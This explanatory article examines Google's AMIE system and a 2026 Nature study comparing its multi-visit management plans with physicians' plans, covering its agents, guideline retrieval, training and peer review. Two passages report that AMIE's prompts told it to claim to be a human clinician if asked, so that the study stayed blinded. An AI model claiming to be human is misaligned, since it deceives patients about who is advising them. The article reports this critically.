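# Google's AMIE and the 2026 Nature study of disease management over several visits

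## What managing a disease involves, and what the study asked

AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a research system for medical conversation and reasoning that Google builds on its Gemini language models. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues), published in *Nature* in June 2026, tested how well AMIE looks after patients over several visits. AMIE and 21 primary care physicians (doctors of first contact, such as family doctors) saw the same 100 simulated patients, played by actors over text chat, for three visits each. AMIE saw all 100, and the physicians divided them among themselves. After every visit, AMIE or the physician wrote a plan of tests, treatment and follow-up. Specialist doctors, who did not know whose plan they were reading, rated AMIE's plans no worse than the physicians' overall, more specific,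 and closer to clinical guidelines. AMIE is not a product, and the researchers write that their findings "do not suggest that AMIE is ready for clinical care".

### Naming a disease and managing it

Suppose a woman of 58 feels well, but the machine at her pharmacy shows a blood pressure of 152 over 94. Diagnosis is the easy part in her case, because a week of readings at home will settle whether she has high blood pressure. If she does, her doctor has to decide which tests to order to check for kidney damage or a hidden cause. The doctor also has to decide whether to start a drug now, and if so which one and at what dose, or have her try eating less salt first. They then need to plan when she should come back, and what to do if her blood pressure has not fallen by then or the tablets make her ankles swell. If she took a similar tablet years ago and hated it, the plan may have to change even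 though the diagnosis is the same.

Researchers in medical education call the first kind of thinking diagnostic reasoning and the second management reasoning. *Management reasoning scripts*, a study of simulated consultations, defines the second in the usual way, as the thinking by which clinicians combine their knowledge of the patient and of medicine with the patient's preferences and the circumstances to decide on treatment, further tests, follow-up visits and the use of limited resources. Doing nothing for the moment also counts as a management decision, and doctors call it "watchful waiting" when they choose it on purpose and set a date to check again.

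A doctor can be good at diagnosis but poor at management. Parsons, Kelleher and colleagues (2026), in *Phenotypes of Management Reasoning Struggle in Postgraduate Medical Education*, interviewed 20 leaders of American training programmes about 15 junior doctors who had needed extra help with management. One supervisor said of a trainee, "He was good at coming up with a differential" (the list of diseases that might explain the symptoms), but deciding what to do about them was a real challenge. Other trainees made a reasonable first plan but could not change it. One would not adapt even as a patient visibly got worse and the nurses kept prompting her. The researchers chose cases in which management had gone wrong, so the interviews don't show how common the problem is. They do show why a test of management needs more than one visit, since a doctor who cannot change a plan can still look competent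 at the first.

A written management plan is a list. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* includes one that AMIE wrote for Gurmeet, a fictional man with headaches, sweating and high blood pressure. The hidden cause in the scenario is a pheochromocytoma, a rare tumour that releases adrenaline-like hormones. For the visit itself, the plan lists questions about his symptoms and medicines and a blood pressure reading in both arms. It then lists orders for a heart tracing, kidney tests, and blood and urine tests for traces of the tumour's hormones, with a scan only if those tests point to the tumour. Gurmeet is to cut down on salt, take paracetamol for the headaches and return in one to two weeks. If the tests confirm the tumour, he is to see a hormone specialist and a surgeon. Several items include a reference to a guideline.

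The plan is sensible but incomplete. According to the note above it, it lacks genetic testing, which could be appropriate for this tumour. A grader has to decide how much to deduct for that.

### Why a plan is harder to grade than a diagnosis

A diagnosis usually turns out to be right or wrong. In *Management Reasoning*, Cook, Durning and colleagues (2019) describe it as classification, in which the doctor labels a pattern of symptoms, signs and test results, and neither the patient's wishes nor the clinic's budget should affect the label. They describe management as a negotiation in which wishes and budgets are part of the problem. Several answers are usually reasonable, and the right one may change within a couple of months. One competent doctor might start the woman with a blood pressure of 152 over 94 on a tablet today, while another, equally competent, might give her two months to change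 her diet because she has asked for that. An examiner with a single answer key would have to fail one of them, and the mark would mostly measure agreement with whoever wrote the key.

A grader also can't treat caution as the safe default. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a randomised trial of physicians working with and without a language model, describes management as a choice among courses of action that all carry some risk, including waiting. Early researchers largely avoided these difficulties. According to the supplement, they studied decisions with a clear right answer, such as which antibiotic to give once the laboratory has identified the microbe.

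Liévin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to "context specificity", meaning that two physicians with the same patient and the same information may decide differently because their circumstances differ. They cite *On context specificity and management reasoning* (Boyle, Walters and colleagues, 2025), in which 20 senior medical students went through two ten-minute consultations with identical clinical content. The researchers added contextual details meant to distract the students in one consultation, and the average management score fell from 5.48 to 3.5 with those details present.

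That experiment supports a narrower point than the one it is cited for. The distractions were meant to lead students away from a correct plan, so the lower score reflects mistakes and isn't evidence about cases where two different plans are both defensible. The average diagnosis score also fell, from 0.88 to 0.58. Cook and colleagues' argument from the nature of the task better supports the claim that good doctors may legitimately differ, and any practising doctor could supply examples.

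In *Assessment of management reasoning*, Cook, Durning and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten videos of staged consultations to work out how to test this kind of reasoning fairly. They concluded that an assessment should give special attention to communication, to how the doctor works the patient's preferences into the plan, and to prognosis, the forecast of how the illness will go. It should also vary the patients' values, their resources and the health system around them, as well as the disease. Liévin and colleagues drew on earlier work from the same line of research for one of their grading forms.

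### The OSCE

The researchers based the test on a format that medical schools already use, the Objective Structured Clinical Examination, or OSCE. In an OSCE, a student interviews a trained actor who plays a patient from a written script, then decides what to do. Examiners mark the student on a rubric they fixed beforehand. Because the script stays the same, every candidate faces the same patient, which isn't possible on a hospital ward. According to the supplement, examiners combine case-specific checklists with an overall judgement, since a live conversation has no single correct course. The subjects range from ordinary diagnosis to counselling and end-of-life conversations. Licensing bodies in many countries rely on examinations of this kind, such as PACES in the United Kingdom.

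The study moved the format to an online text chat and spread each case over three visits, with new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment emerging between visits. Earlier studies of language models on management questions had used static written cases, without any conversation.

The OSCE makes grading possible partly by using cases that leave less room for disagreement than real ones do. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios "had definitive answers" and that they constrained the cases so that raters could score them reliably. The researchers also grant that patient actors, although the gold standard for examining trainees, do not represent clinical care. A young doctor who passes an OSCE has usually spent years with real patients under supervision, and the licensing body can take that into account. The same score from AMIE comes with much less supporting evidence.

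### The guidelines

The definitive answers came from two British sources. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, publishes recommendations for health and social care. Independent committees of professionals and lay members write them from research evidence and consult interested parties. BMJ Best Practice is a reference tool that clinicians use when deciding on a diagnosis or treatment, and it supplies expert opinion where evidence is thin or contradictory. The scenario writers linked each case to one document from each source and wrote a reference plan for each visit that agreed with both documents. AMIE and the physicians could search the same collection of 627 documents.

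Grading against guidelines gave the raters a firmer standard than personal taste, but it also built into the test the idea that good management means following guidelines. Following a guideline is often right, and Liévin and colleagues cite evidence that it improves care. They also cite research in which experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do, and Parsons and colleagues describe the plans of doctors early in training as guideline-based and rather inflexible. A high mark for following guidelines therefore doesn't establish good judgement. The choice of British guidelines was a further difficulty, because the physicians worked in Canada and India and may not have used them much in their daily practice.

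### Language models and the context window

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. With further training, it can hold a conversation, answer questions and write documents. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at one time, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the developers supply. The model cannot use information outside the window unless it learned the same facts in training.

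The size of the context window matters a great deal for a system that has to consult guidelines. The figures here come from the journal's *Peer Review File*, which holds the referees' reports and the authors' replies. The earlier AMIE ran on Google's PaLM 2, which had a window of 8,000 tokens, while the AMIE in this study ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had 2 million. A single guideline typically fills 30 to 50 pages, and the six or so that AMIE consulted for a case came to about 256,000 tokens, or more than 40,000 each. The old window could not have held even one guideline of average length. The entire collection runs to 10.5 million tokens, too many even for the new window, so AMIE had to pick out the relevant documents first.

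### From one conversation to three

The earlier AMIE was built for diagnosis. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) compared it with 20 primary care physicians on 159 scenarios. That study also used patient actors and text chat, but each case had only one conversation. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. Specialists rated AMIE higher than the physicians on 30 of 32 measures, and the patient actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

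To find the source of AMIE's advantage, the researchers also had it diagnose patients from transcripts of the physicians' conversations. It did about as well as it had with its own conversations, which suggests that it was no better than the physicians at getting information from patients but was better at interpreting it. An automated grader made that comparison, so it deserves less weight than the specialists' ratings. The physicians were also working in a medium few of them would use for a consultation.

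Tu and colleagues had specialists judge management plans, but only the plan at the end of one conversation. There were no follow-up visits at which a patient might report a side effect. The advice could also be vague. Liévin and colleagues say that previous versions might have suggested "prescribe an antibiotic" without naming the drug, the dose or the number of days. They asked whether a rebuilt AMIE could write a plan that someone could carry out, keep to the guidelines, and revise the plan as the case developed, and whether specialists would find the results at least as good as those of practising physicians. Because the patients were actors, the study could not test whether patients get better.

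### When the work was done

Both studies appeared as preprints, versions that researchers post before a journal has reviewed them, more than a year before *Nature* published them. The preprint of the diagnostic study appeared in January 2024, and the journal published the study in April 2025. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) posted the preprint of the management study, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, in March 2025. *Nature* accepted the article on 4 June 2026 and published it on 17 June. In the same week it published a study of another medical system, MIRA. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that researchers tested MIRA on more than 500 emergency department cases. On the day the management study was published, Google released a short post, *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health*, in which Schaekermann (2026) wrote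 that AMIE "matched clinicians in overall management reasoning".

The preprint and the article describe the same 100 scenarios and 21 physicians, but their scores differ. The preprint's scores use one specialist's rating per case. The authors collected two more ratings per case during the review, and the article's scores use all three.

The version of AMIE that the specialists graded dates from before March 2025, so it was at least fifteen months old when the article came out. The authors told the referees that Gemini 1.5 Flash was the most advanced base model available to them when they ran the study, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash arrived later. By publication, the article's reference list included Gemini 3.5 Flash. The study's scores apply to the older system and don't show how well a system Google built on a newer model would perform.

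## How AMIE turns a conversation into a plan

A patient in a text chat expects an answer within seconds, but a language model needs much longer to work through several clinical guidelines. Liévin and colleagues therefore split AMIE into two programs, which they call agents. The dialogue agent chats with the patient, while the Mx agent (Mx is short for management) reads guidelines and writes the management plan in the background.

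The researchers took the idea from Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which divides human thought into a quick, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one. Liévin and Palepu (2025), in *From diagnosis to treatment*, Google's announcement of the preprint, also see similarities to how human clinicians approach management. The comparison fits the agents' timing, but it isn't evidence that either agent reasons like a doctor.

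### From a message to a reply

If Gurmeet, the fictional man with headaches, sweating and high blood pressure, types that his headaches come on suddenly, the dialogue agent calls its language model three times in sequence before he sees an answer.

In the first call, the model plans the agent's next step using the conversation so far, the agent's stored notes on Gurmeet and the researchers' checklist. The checklist covers whether the agent has his age, his medical and family history and his medicines, whether it has enough information to tell the likely diagnosis from the alternatives, and whether it has given him its recommendations and he has acknowledged them. The model then lists at most five things to say or ask next, or explains why the visit can end. For Gurmeet, these might include asking how long each headache lasts and whether his heart races at the same time.

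In the second call, the model drafts a message that follows the list. The researchers instructed it to ask no more than two or three questions at once, and to answer any question from the patient before asking its own. In the third call, it edits the draft, removing anything that contradicts what it knows about Gurmeet and any questions he has already answered. It must not add new medical advice at this stage. The reply can go out a few seconds after his message arrives.

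The prompts printed in the supplement also tell the model to say it is a human clinician if the subject comes up, presumably because the patient actors were not supposed to know whether they were chatting with AMIE or a physician. A service for real patients would have to drop this instruction. In one of the training dialogues in the same document, the doctor introduces itself as AMIE, a medical language model from Google, so the study's prompts had to override that part of the model's training.

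### What AMIE stores between messages and visits

The researchers call the stored notes the agent's state. One part is a patient summary with ten headings, such as the main complaint, the medicines and the family history, with separate headings for symptoms the patient has confirmed and symptoms the patient has ruled out. Another part is the differential diagnosis, which gives one probable disease and lists alternatives in order of likelihood. The state also includes the latest management plan and the visit number, which determines whether the agent uses its prompts for a first visit or for a follow-up. When Gurmeet comes back with his test results, the model has access to all of this and the earlier conversations.

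The dialogue agent updates the summary and the diagnoses itself. It calls the Mx agent for the plan and continues the conversation while the Mx agent works. Cheng-Kuang Wu, a referee who signed the reviews, asked whether background updates would leave the dialogue agent replying from old information. The authors answered in the *Peer Review File* that only the plan updates in the background and that it may lag by a few turns. The published article, however, still describes the whole state as updating in the background.

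Suppose Gurmeet mentions late in the chat that he has been taking a decongestant, which can raise blood pressure. The dialogue agent always has the full transcript, so it receives this information immediately, but the plan it is using may date from before he mentioned the drug. The authors told Wu that the plan stays stable in most turns, but they gave no figure.

When the conversation ends, the Mx agent writes a final plan from everything the patient has disclosed. AMIE uses this plan to answer the post-questionnaire, the form that the specialists graded, so the lag did not leave the graded plans out of date. The lag could still affect the chat, because the dialogue agent uses the latest available plan to guide its questions, and the advice Gurmeet hears may come from a slightly older plan than the one on the form.

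### Finding the guidelines

The whole collection of guidelines is too large for the context window, so the Mx agent first chooses about six documents to read. Together they have to fit into 256,000 tokens, or 2.4% of the collection.

The researchers prepared the documents before any patient arrived. A language model wrote an abstract of up to 1,000 words for each document, covering the patients it applies to, the clinical questions it answers, and the conditions, treatments and drugs it mentions. The researchers then used a model called Gecko to turn each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets a computer measure how close two texts are in meaning.

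When Gurmeet's case comes in, the Mx agent writes up to five search queries in ordinary English. It is instructed to cover likely and unlikely diagnoses, existing conditions that still need care, and possible drug interactions. One query might be about high blood pressure with headaches and sweating in a man of his age, and another about tests for a suspected adrenal tumour. The system ranks NICE and BMJ Best Practice documents separately by how close their embeddings are to each query. It then takes the next best document from each publisher in turn until the space is full, so the selection includes BMJ Best Practice documents even though NICE supplies 527 of the 627 documents.

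The model then receives the full text of the chosen documents. Many similar systems cut documents into short passages and retrieve only those closest to the query. Liévin and colleagues avoided this partly because mistakes in a chain of retrieval steps can compound. Providing the whole guideline also preserves its headings and tables, and keeps a recommendation near the start together with an exception thirty pages later.

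The search can still miss a guideline that the patient needs, and the model then has to rely on what it learned in training. The researchers tested the search on 20 practice scenarios, separate from the 100 in the main study. With 256,000 tokens of space, it found more than 90% of the guidelines that the scenario writers had listed as references, though other documents may sometimes have served as well.

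### Four drafts and one plan

While the search runs, the Mx agent writes four draft plans in parallel, without seeing any guidelines. The drafts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. In a final call, the agent receives the patient's case, the four drafts and the full text of the guidelines, and merges everything into one plan. The merging prompt presents the drafts as the work of different clinicians, although one model wrote them all. It also instructs the model to remove items that don't fit and keep only what matters. The researchers found that the drafts together covered a wider range of tests and treatments, and that plans made this way did better in an automated comparison.

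Writing a plan takes about 30 seconds without the guidelines and about 50 seconds with them. AMIE writes the four drafts in parallel, so a full run takes about 80 seconds. The researchers had aimed for no more than a minute, to keep the two agents in sync. A patient can send several messages in that time, so the plan lags behind the conversation.

Because AMIE drafts plans before it sees the guidelines, a recommendation can come from the model's training and acquire a citation only during the merge. Liévin and colleagues describe citing as an integral part of the model's reasoning, in contrast to systems that attach references afterwards. That is accurate for the final call, but when an item is carried over from a draft, the model is looking for support for advice it already has. This check is still useful, as it is when a doctor settles on a drug and then looks it up, but the citation doesn't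 show where the idea came from.

### What the output format guarantees

In the final call, the model must write an analysis of the patient, then a list of goals, and then the plan with its citations. The researchers call the record of these steps a reasoning trace. The plan has separate lists for tests to do during the visit, tests to order for later, and treatments or other actions.

The researchers enforced this format with decoding constraints. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. At each step, a decoding constraint rules out every token that would break a preset format, and the model picks from the rest. Liévin and colleagues defined the format in a short piece of computer code that includes the IDs of the guidelines retrieved for the patient. Suppose the search for Gurmeet has returned several documents, including ng136 (from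 NICE) and bmj163 (from BMJ Best Practice). When the model reaches a citation, it can only write an ID from that list, so it cannot cite an invented guideline.

Language models often make up references, and this method prevents that completely. It also ensures that the dialogue agent receives a plan in a usable format. But a citation to a real document may still be wrong. The model could cite bmj163 for a drug that the document warns against, and the output would satisfy every constraint. The researchers instructed the model to cite a document only when it contains supporting information, but the constraints can't enforce that instruction. The format also permits items with no citation. Each code identifies a whole document, so a doctor checking the advice has to find the relevant passage.

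Some items in AMIE's plans were poorly supported. The authors gave the referees two detailed sample scenarios with commentary. For one, they noted that AMIE's plan "included certain items that were not supported by the referenced guidelines". For the other, they judged some items reasonable although the guidelines did not explicitly mention them. The authors chose these scenarios to show both strengths and weaknesses, so the examples can't be used to estimate an error rate. They do show that a recommendation can have a valid code without being supported by the guidelines.

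### How the researchers trained the model

The researchers trained the dialogue agent's model before the study, starting from Gemini 1.5 Flash. The Mx agent's behaviour seems to come mainly from the prompts, retrieval and constraints described above.

AMIE's older training data included follow-up visits without any account of the earlier ones. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model, write the missing background. They also used it to create new conversations covering up to three visits with the same invented patient. For these, the model began with a description of the patient, based on medical information from a web search. It then outlined each visit, including the patient's condition, what the patient and the doctor each wanted, and what the doctor had learned by the end. From each outline it wrote a conversation of 20 to 40 messages, then criticised and revised it.

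One example in the supplement concerns a child called Javier. At the second visit, the doctor tells his parents that his heart tracing is normal but his blood has high levels of muscle enzymes. The doctor suspects a disease of the nerves and muscles and recommends taking a small sample of muscle. According to the model's critique, the explanation was clear but there was too little detail about the possible diseases and their treatment.

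Gemini 1.5 Pro also filtered the finished conversations, rejecting those in which the doctor invented facts about the patient, gave a diagnosis too early or failed to refer an emergency. The filter counted an attempt to prescribe medicine as bad behaviour, so the model that talks to patients learned from doctors who mostly did not prescribe. The Mx agent, which writes the plans, is instead instructed to prescribe, with the drug's name and dose. Using one model to write, criticise and filter the conversations was efficient, but a medical error that Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't recognise could have passed through every stage.

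The training then had two phases. In the first, fine-tuning, the model learned to predict the doctor's next message from everything that came before it. For the new conversations, the researchers joined the visits into one transcript and inserted test results and other news between visits. They also trained the model on medical questions, summaries of health records and real consultations.

The second phase was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes highly scored answers more likely. The scores came from a reward model, a separate model trained on pairs of answers to predict which one a judge would prefer. Liévin and colleagues list 2,043 pairs judged by humans and 2,440 judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

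People chose between two machine-written answers in only 470 of the 2,043 pairs. In the other 1,573, all about heart disease or breast cancer, one answer came from a human expert and counted as the better one by default.

Reinforcement learning used 13,104 examples from single-visit conversations and 191 medical exam questions, but none of the new multi-visit conversations. The model therefore practiced following a patient over time during fine-tuning, and the stored state and follow-up prompts helped it do so during the study.

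### The plan for Gurmeet

Gurmeet's plan, an example of what the whole process produces, has 14 items: four for the visit itself, five tests to order, and five treatments or other actions. The visit is online, so those four have to be things he can do at home, such as answering questions or measuring his own blood pressure.

The plan cites both bmj163 and ng136 for the tests for the tumour's hormones, but only bmj163 for the later scan and the referral to a hormone specialist and a surgeon. It draws on four documents in total. Ten of its 14 items have at least one citation, and the other four are a detailed history of the headaches, a review of his medicines, paracetamol for the pain and the follow-up appointment. A headache history or an appointment hardly needs a reference, but a doctor might want one for the paracetamol, since the patient may have a tumour that makes some medicines dangerous.

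The first referee, who remained anonymous, compared the plan with BMJ's guidance on this tumour. The referee pointed out the missing genetic testing, which the authors conceded, and said the plan did not consider whether Gurmeet was in a hypertensive crisis, a rise in blood pressure so severe that it can damage organs and may need emergency treatment. The authors first defended the plan on the second point because it includes measuring his blood pressure and reviewing his medicines, which are "potentially consistent with that consideration". But they added a note to the published plan that AMIE could have considered a crisis explicitly.

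The omission of the crisis is more serious, because a crisis has to be recognised the same day. Genetic testing follows a confirmed diagnosis, so a doctor could add it at a later visit without much harm. Under the plan, Gurmeet measures his blood pressure, but there is no reading at which he should go to hospital. The plan does include advice to seek immediate help for severe headaches, palpitations or excessive sweating, but he came to the visit with headaches and sweating, so he would have trouble knowing whether that advice already applied to him.

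The omissions also suggest a limit of retrieval. AMIE cited bmj163 for every item specific to the tumour, and the referee presumably consulted the same guidance. If so, AMIE left out two of the guidance's points even though the relevant text was in its context window.

The referee also called the case contrived, because this rare disease seldom presents so obviously. The authors replied that they had deliberately included plenty of clues to test whether AMIE would recognise and investigate a rare disease that a doctor must not miss. AMIE passed, since its plan includes the right hormone tests from the start.

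### Errors in the reasoning traces

The first referee and the authors argued longest about the text that AMIE produces on the way to a plan. One published trace concerned a patient with a major depressive episode who was taking the antidepressant escitalopram. It listed the emergency symptoms of heart attack and stroke, as well as the signs of worsening depression, as important things to teach the patient. The referee objected that the heart attack and stroke advice made no sense for this patient, and noted that the trace mentioned asking about side effects without naming any.

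The authors agreed that heart attack and stroke are not expected side effects of escitalopram. They pointed out that the advice did not appear in the final plan, which they considered appropriate. They also added a note about "latent reasoning errors" to the figure. The referee was not reassured and asked how often such errors occur and how often they lead to a wrong answer.

The authors had no count, and replied that having expert clinicians review every trace would be prohibitive. They estimated that the study had produced more than 1,200 traces, at least four for each of 300 conversations. In the next round of review, the referee argued that if AMIE can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, "there will definitely be cases where it leads to the wrong answer".

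One example isn't enough to support "definitely". The final call merges several drafts under an instruction to remove whatever doesn't fit, and a later step may catch an error from an earlier one. Specialists graded the finished plans, so the plan scores already reflect any errors they noticed. The referee's concern is stronger for patients unlike the 100 in the study. Nobody can say how well errors would be kept out of plans in new cases without knowing how often the reasoning goes wrong and what stops an error from reaching the plan.

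The paper's defence on cost is also weak, because estimating the error rate doesn't require reading every trace. A random sample of 100 would have been enough to estimate it to within about ten percentage points. The study had already recruited 30 specialists to grade its consultations, so checking a sample of that size was feasible.

In early experiments, the authors tried to reduce the errors by adding separate agents to criticise the reasoning and check individual citations. These agents needed much more computing and time but improved the final plans only marginally. The authors conceded that the tested system cannot guarantee reasoning free of latent errors. They expanded the article's limitations and named these errors among the problems to solve before any use in real care.

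Wu found this acceptable, arguing that nobody can yet eliminate reasoning errors from language models and that the article states the problem clearly. In a final comment, the first referee welcomed the authors' decision to release all 120 scenarios and did not mention the traces again. Wu hoped the release would help other researchers study the errors. However, the authors' description of the material lists AMIE's conversations and its answers to the post-questionnaires, but not the traces. Outsiders can look for mistakes in what AMIE told patients and wrote on the forms, but they would need the traces to count errors that appeared in neither.

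The authors also value the traces because they let people inspect how AMIE reached a plan. Inspecting the trace did expose the mistake in the depression case. But that trace contained advice that the plan omitted, so a doctor can't treat a trace as a complete explanation of the plan.

### A referee tries the system

During the review, *Nature* gave the referees access to an interactive version of AMIE that they could start from any of the three visits. The first referee found it "very slow and clunky" and had difficulty getting through a scenario. AMIE asked many questions, and the referee compared it to "a medical student without diagnostic abilities". The referee thought a good doctor would have narrowed down the diagnosis with fewer, more discerning questions.

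The authors blamed the delay on shared Google servers, where requests waited in a queue, and expected dedicated hardware to fix it. That is plausible, but AMIE's design makes it sensitive to such delays because each reply needs three model calls in sequence, and each call may have to wait in the queue.

The authors conceded that AMIE's approach to asking questions can differ from an experienced physician's and may sometimes resemble a trainee's "systematic thoroughness". A likely reason is that the planning prompt requires the model to check, before ending a visit, whether it knows the patient's medical, family, social and medication history, which encourages it to keep asking. However, the prompt for drafting replies includes an instruction to keep questions targeted.

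In their defence, the researchers cited the ratings of patient actors and specialists, who preferred AMIE's conversations without knowing which ones were AMIE's. Those ratings cover far more conversations than one referee could try, and the referee knew the replies came from a machine. But the referee was a physician using AMIE directly, whereas the specialists read finished transcripts, so they could see how many questions AMIE asked but didn't experience the wait for each one.

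## The simulated patients, the three visits and the physicians

Clinicians in Canada and India invented the 100 patients in the study, and 21 trained actors played them over text chat. AMIE's scores are hard to interpret without knowing roughly how difficult those patients were to care for and how good the physicians were. Readers can partly check both in the scenarios that Liévin and colleagues released, two of which include the physicians' side.

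### How the researchers built a scenario

The 100 scenarios cover 50 conditions. Some are everyday complaints, such as migraine, asthma and urinary tract infection. Others are emergencies or serious diseases, such as heart attack, lung cancer and epilepsy. A few are conditions family doctors seldom see, such as frontotemporal dementia or Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, an electrical fault in the heart.

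The writers prepared two scenarios for each condition, the second harder than the first. In the harder scenario, the patient may give inconsistent information, for example by not being fully truthful, or may have several diseases, so that treating one could worsen another. A scenario could also combine both difficulties.

The conditions fall into five specialty groups, each with 20 scenarios: the heart and circulation; the lungs and airways; obstetrics, gynaecology and urology; the digestive system; and the nerves, muscles and joints. Clinicians in Canada wrote half the scenarios in each group, and clinicians in India wrote the other half.

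Every condition has two scenarios, which spreads the test widely but makes Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, a much rarer condition in real life, appear as often as high blood pressure. The researchers acknowledge that this mix of cases doesn't represent a real practice, so a score of 90% across these patients doesn't show how often a plan would be good in one.

Each scenario has one true diagnosis, which was fixed in advance along with the scenario's two guidelines and reference plans. For each of the three visits, the writers set out the patient's symptoms, history and any new test results. The actor's script separates what the patient volunteers from what the patient reveals only if the doctor asks. It also lists the patient's worries and some questions to ask the doctor.

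The first referee wondered in the *Peer Review File* how "well packaged" the information was. It was quite neatly packaged in the released conversations, where the actors often repeated their scripts almost word for word, and one reply even begins with the script's opening quotation mark. A physician who asked a single question about pain could therefore get a tidy paragraph on its timing, character and triggers, which few real patients would supply.

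The specialist graders trained on the same 20 practice scenarios that the researchers had used to develop AMIE's plan-writing. None of these scenarios appeared in the main test, but Liévin and colleagues list four conditions in both sets: high blood pressure, asthma, urinary tract infection and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. They account for eight of the 100 test scenarios, so any advantage AMIE gained from practising on the same diseases was probably small. The tumour in Gurmeet's case is only on the practice list.

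### Three visits, played twice

Each actor played a scenario twice, going through all three visits with AMIE and all three with one physician. A random draw decided whether AMIE or the physician came first. Both sides had the same actor, so neither got the better performer. Actors know a case better the second time, but the random order spread that effect over both sides.

At the start of a visit, AMIE or the physician saw a short note with the patient's name, age, sex and reason for coming, along with any new test results. AMIE or the physician then exchanged typed messages with the simulated patient in real time, without sound or video. The researchers chose text because it suits a chatbot, keeps the conversations fairly uniform, and makes it easier to hide who is replying.

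The visits in each scenario were weeks or months apart, but the actual gap was usually about two days and never less than 24 hours. Everyone, including AMIE, was instructed to act as if the longer time had passed. Liévin and colleagues think the short gap probably helped the physicians, since it put little strain on their memory. Any such help must have been modest, because the physicians could take notes and see full transcripts of the earlier visits in the chat window.

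A more important limitation is that the writers fixed the second and third visits in advance, so the patient's condition at the second visit did not depend on what the doctor had decided at the first. If a doctor failed to order the necessary blood tests, the actor could say that the patient had become worried and gone to an emergency department, where the staff ordered them. The actor then continued with the same results.

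The patient's story stayed the same whatever the plan, because otherwise AMIE and the physician would soon have been treating different patients, and nobody could have compared them fairly. But this also meant that a bad plan could do no harm. The three visits tested whether AMIE could take in new information and revise its plan, not whether its earlier advice would have left the patient better or worse off by the next visit.

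### Hiding who was replying

The researchers did not tell the actors or the specialists whether a given conversation came from AMIE or a physician. This blinding was meant to stop people's opinions of AI from affecting their marks. AMIE's prompts also included an instruction to pass as a human clinician, so that asking it directly would not reveal that it was an AI.

AMIE's writing style was barely disguised. In *Detailed view of two sample scenarios*, a supplement to the article, AMIE writes polished messages with numbered questions and bulleted lists, and it often begins by thanking or praising the patient. At the end of one visit it sends nearly the same farewell twice. One of the physicians types "abd" for "and" and "bllod" for "blood". The forms that AMIE and the physician completed after each visit differ even more, because the physician may write one line in a box that AMIE fills with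 a paragraph.

The actors could also have identified AMIE by the speed of its replies. It can produce a long message within seconds, faster than anyone can type it, although delays on a busy server could hide this. Each actor played about five scenarios on average, and so had about 15 conversations with AMIE, all in much the same style. The physicians' styles varied, so an attentive actor could have learned to recognise AMIE's.

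The article doesn't mention asking the actors and specialists to guess the source of each conversation, which would have been a simple check. If many of them could tell, the effect on the scores is unclear, because someone who distrusts medical AI might mark AMIE down and an enthusiast might mark it up. This possibility makes the scores less certain but doesn't show that they are too high.

### The 21 physicians

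Eleven of the physicians worked in Canada and ten in India. All were board-certified, with a median of nine years' experience after residency, the supervised training that follows medical school. In the individual figures that Liévin and colleagues published, experience ranges from three to 25 years, with a median of 11 years in the Canadian group and five and a half in the Indian group.

Each physician looked after an average of about five of the 100 patients and saw the same patients at all three visits. Actors in the same country as the physician, either Canada or India, played the patients.

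After each visit, the physician completed the post-questionnaire by hand, while AMIE generated its answers. The form had space for up to ten possible diagnoses, up to three guidelines from each publisher, and the management plan. Further questions covered any deliberate departures from the guidelines, other acceptable plans, competing priorities, costs and side effects, the patient's outlook with and without treatment, and the need for a video call or an in-person visit. A physician with five patients had to fill in 15 forms.

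The physicians had access to the guideline collection throughout the study, and after a chat they could consult it for as long as they liked. Few doctors have that much time in a clinic. The average NICE document in the collection has about 62,000 characters, and the average BMJ Best Practice document has about 138,000. Reading one of each in full would take more than two hours, so the physicians presumably skimmed. AMIE, by contrast, had the full text of its chosen guidelines each time it wrote a plan.

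### A woman with painful joints

One of the two fully released cases is that of Oluwassen Odozor, a fictional 53-year-old accountant who lives in Nottingham and has had pain in her fingers and feet for four months. She has rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. According to the script, if asked, she will say that her joints are swollen and stiff in the mornings, that her mother had some kind of arthritis, and that she has smoked ten cigarettes a day for 30 years.

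AMIE began the first visit by asking the patient where her pain was, what it felt like and whether it came and went. It then asked about stiffness, swelling, fever and family history. She said the pain was mainly in her knuckles and big toes and the stiffness was worst in the mornings, both of which point towards rheumatoid arthritis. AMIE told her she might have the disease, referred her to a rheumatologist (a specialist in joint disease), and promised blood tests and X-rays.

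The physician asked the patient about her bowels, fevers and rashes, then about her family and other illnesses. In the next message, the physician said they would investigate for rheumatoid arthritis, but never asked which joints hurt or whether they were stiff in the morning. The tests were still good. On their forms, the physician and AMIE both ordered the same five blood tests for inflammation and arthritis and X-rays of the hands and feet. The physician also ordered several more blood tests.

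The physician was also more careful about ibuprofen, asking about kidney problems, stomach ulcers and allergies before telling Oluwassen to continue with it, since it can be dangerous for people with any of these. AMIE gave the same advice without asking. Neither found out that she smoked, although smoking is a risk factor for the disease.

By the second visit her pain had risen to eight out of ten, and the tests confirmed the diagnosis. AMIE explained the results, asked how the pain was affecting her work and dancing, and recommended methotrexate, a drug that slows the disease. Its written plan was to start at 7.5 milligrams once a week and increase the dose gradually, with regular blood tests and folic acid to reduce side effects. The plan also included advice to stop taking ibuprofen.

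AMIE left much of that detail out of the chat. It told the patient to take methotrexate "as prescribed" but did not mention the dose, the weekly schedule, the folic acid or the need to stop ibuprofen. A real prescription label would supply some of this. But the specialists who graded the plan had both the conversation and the form, and the form was considerably better than what AMIE told Oluwassen.

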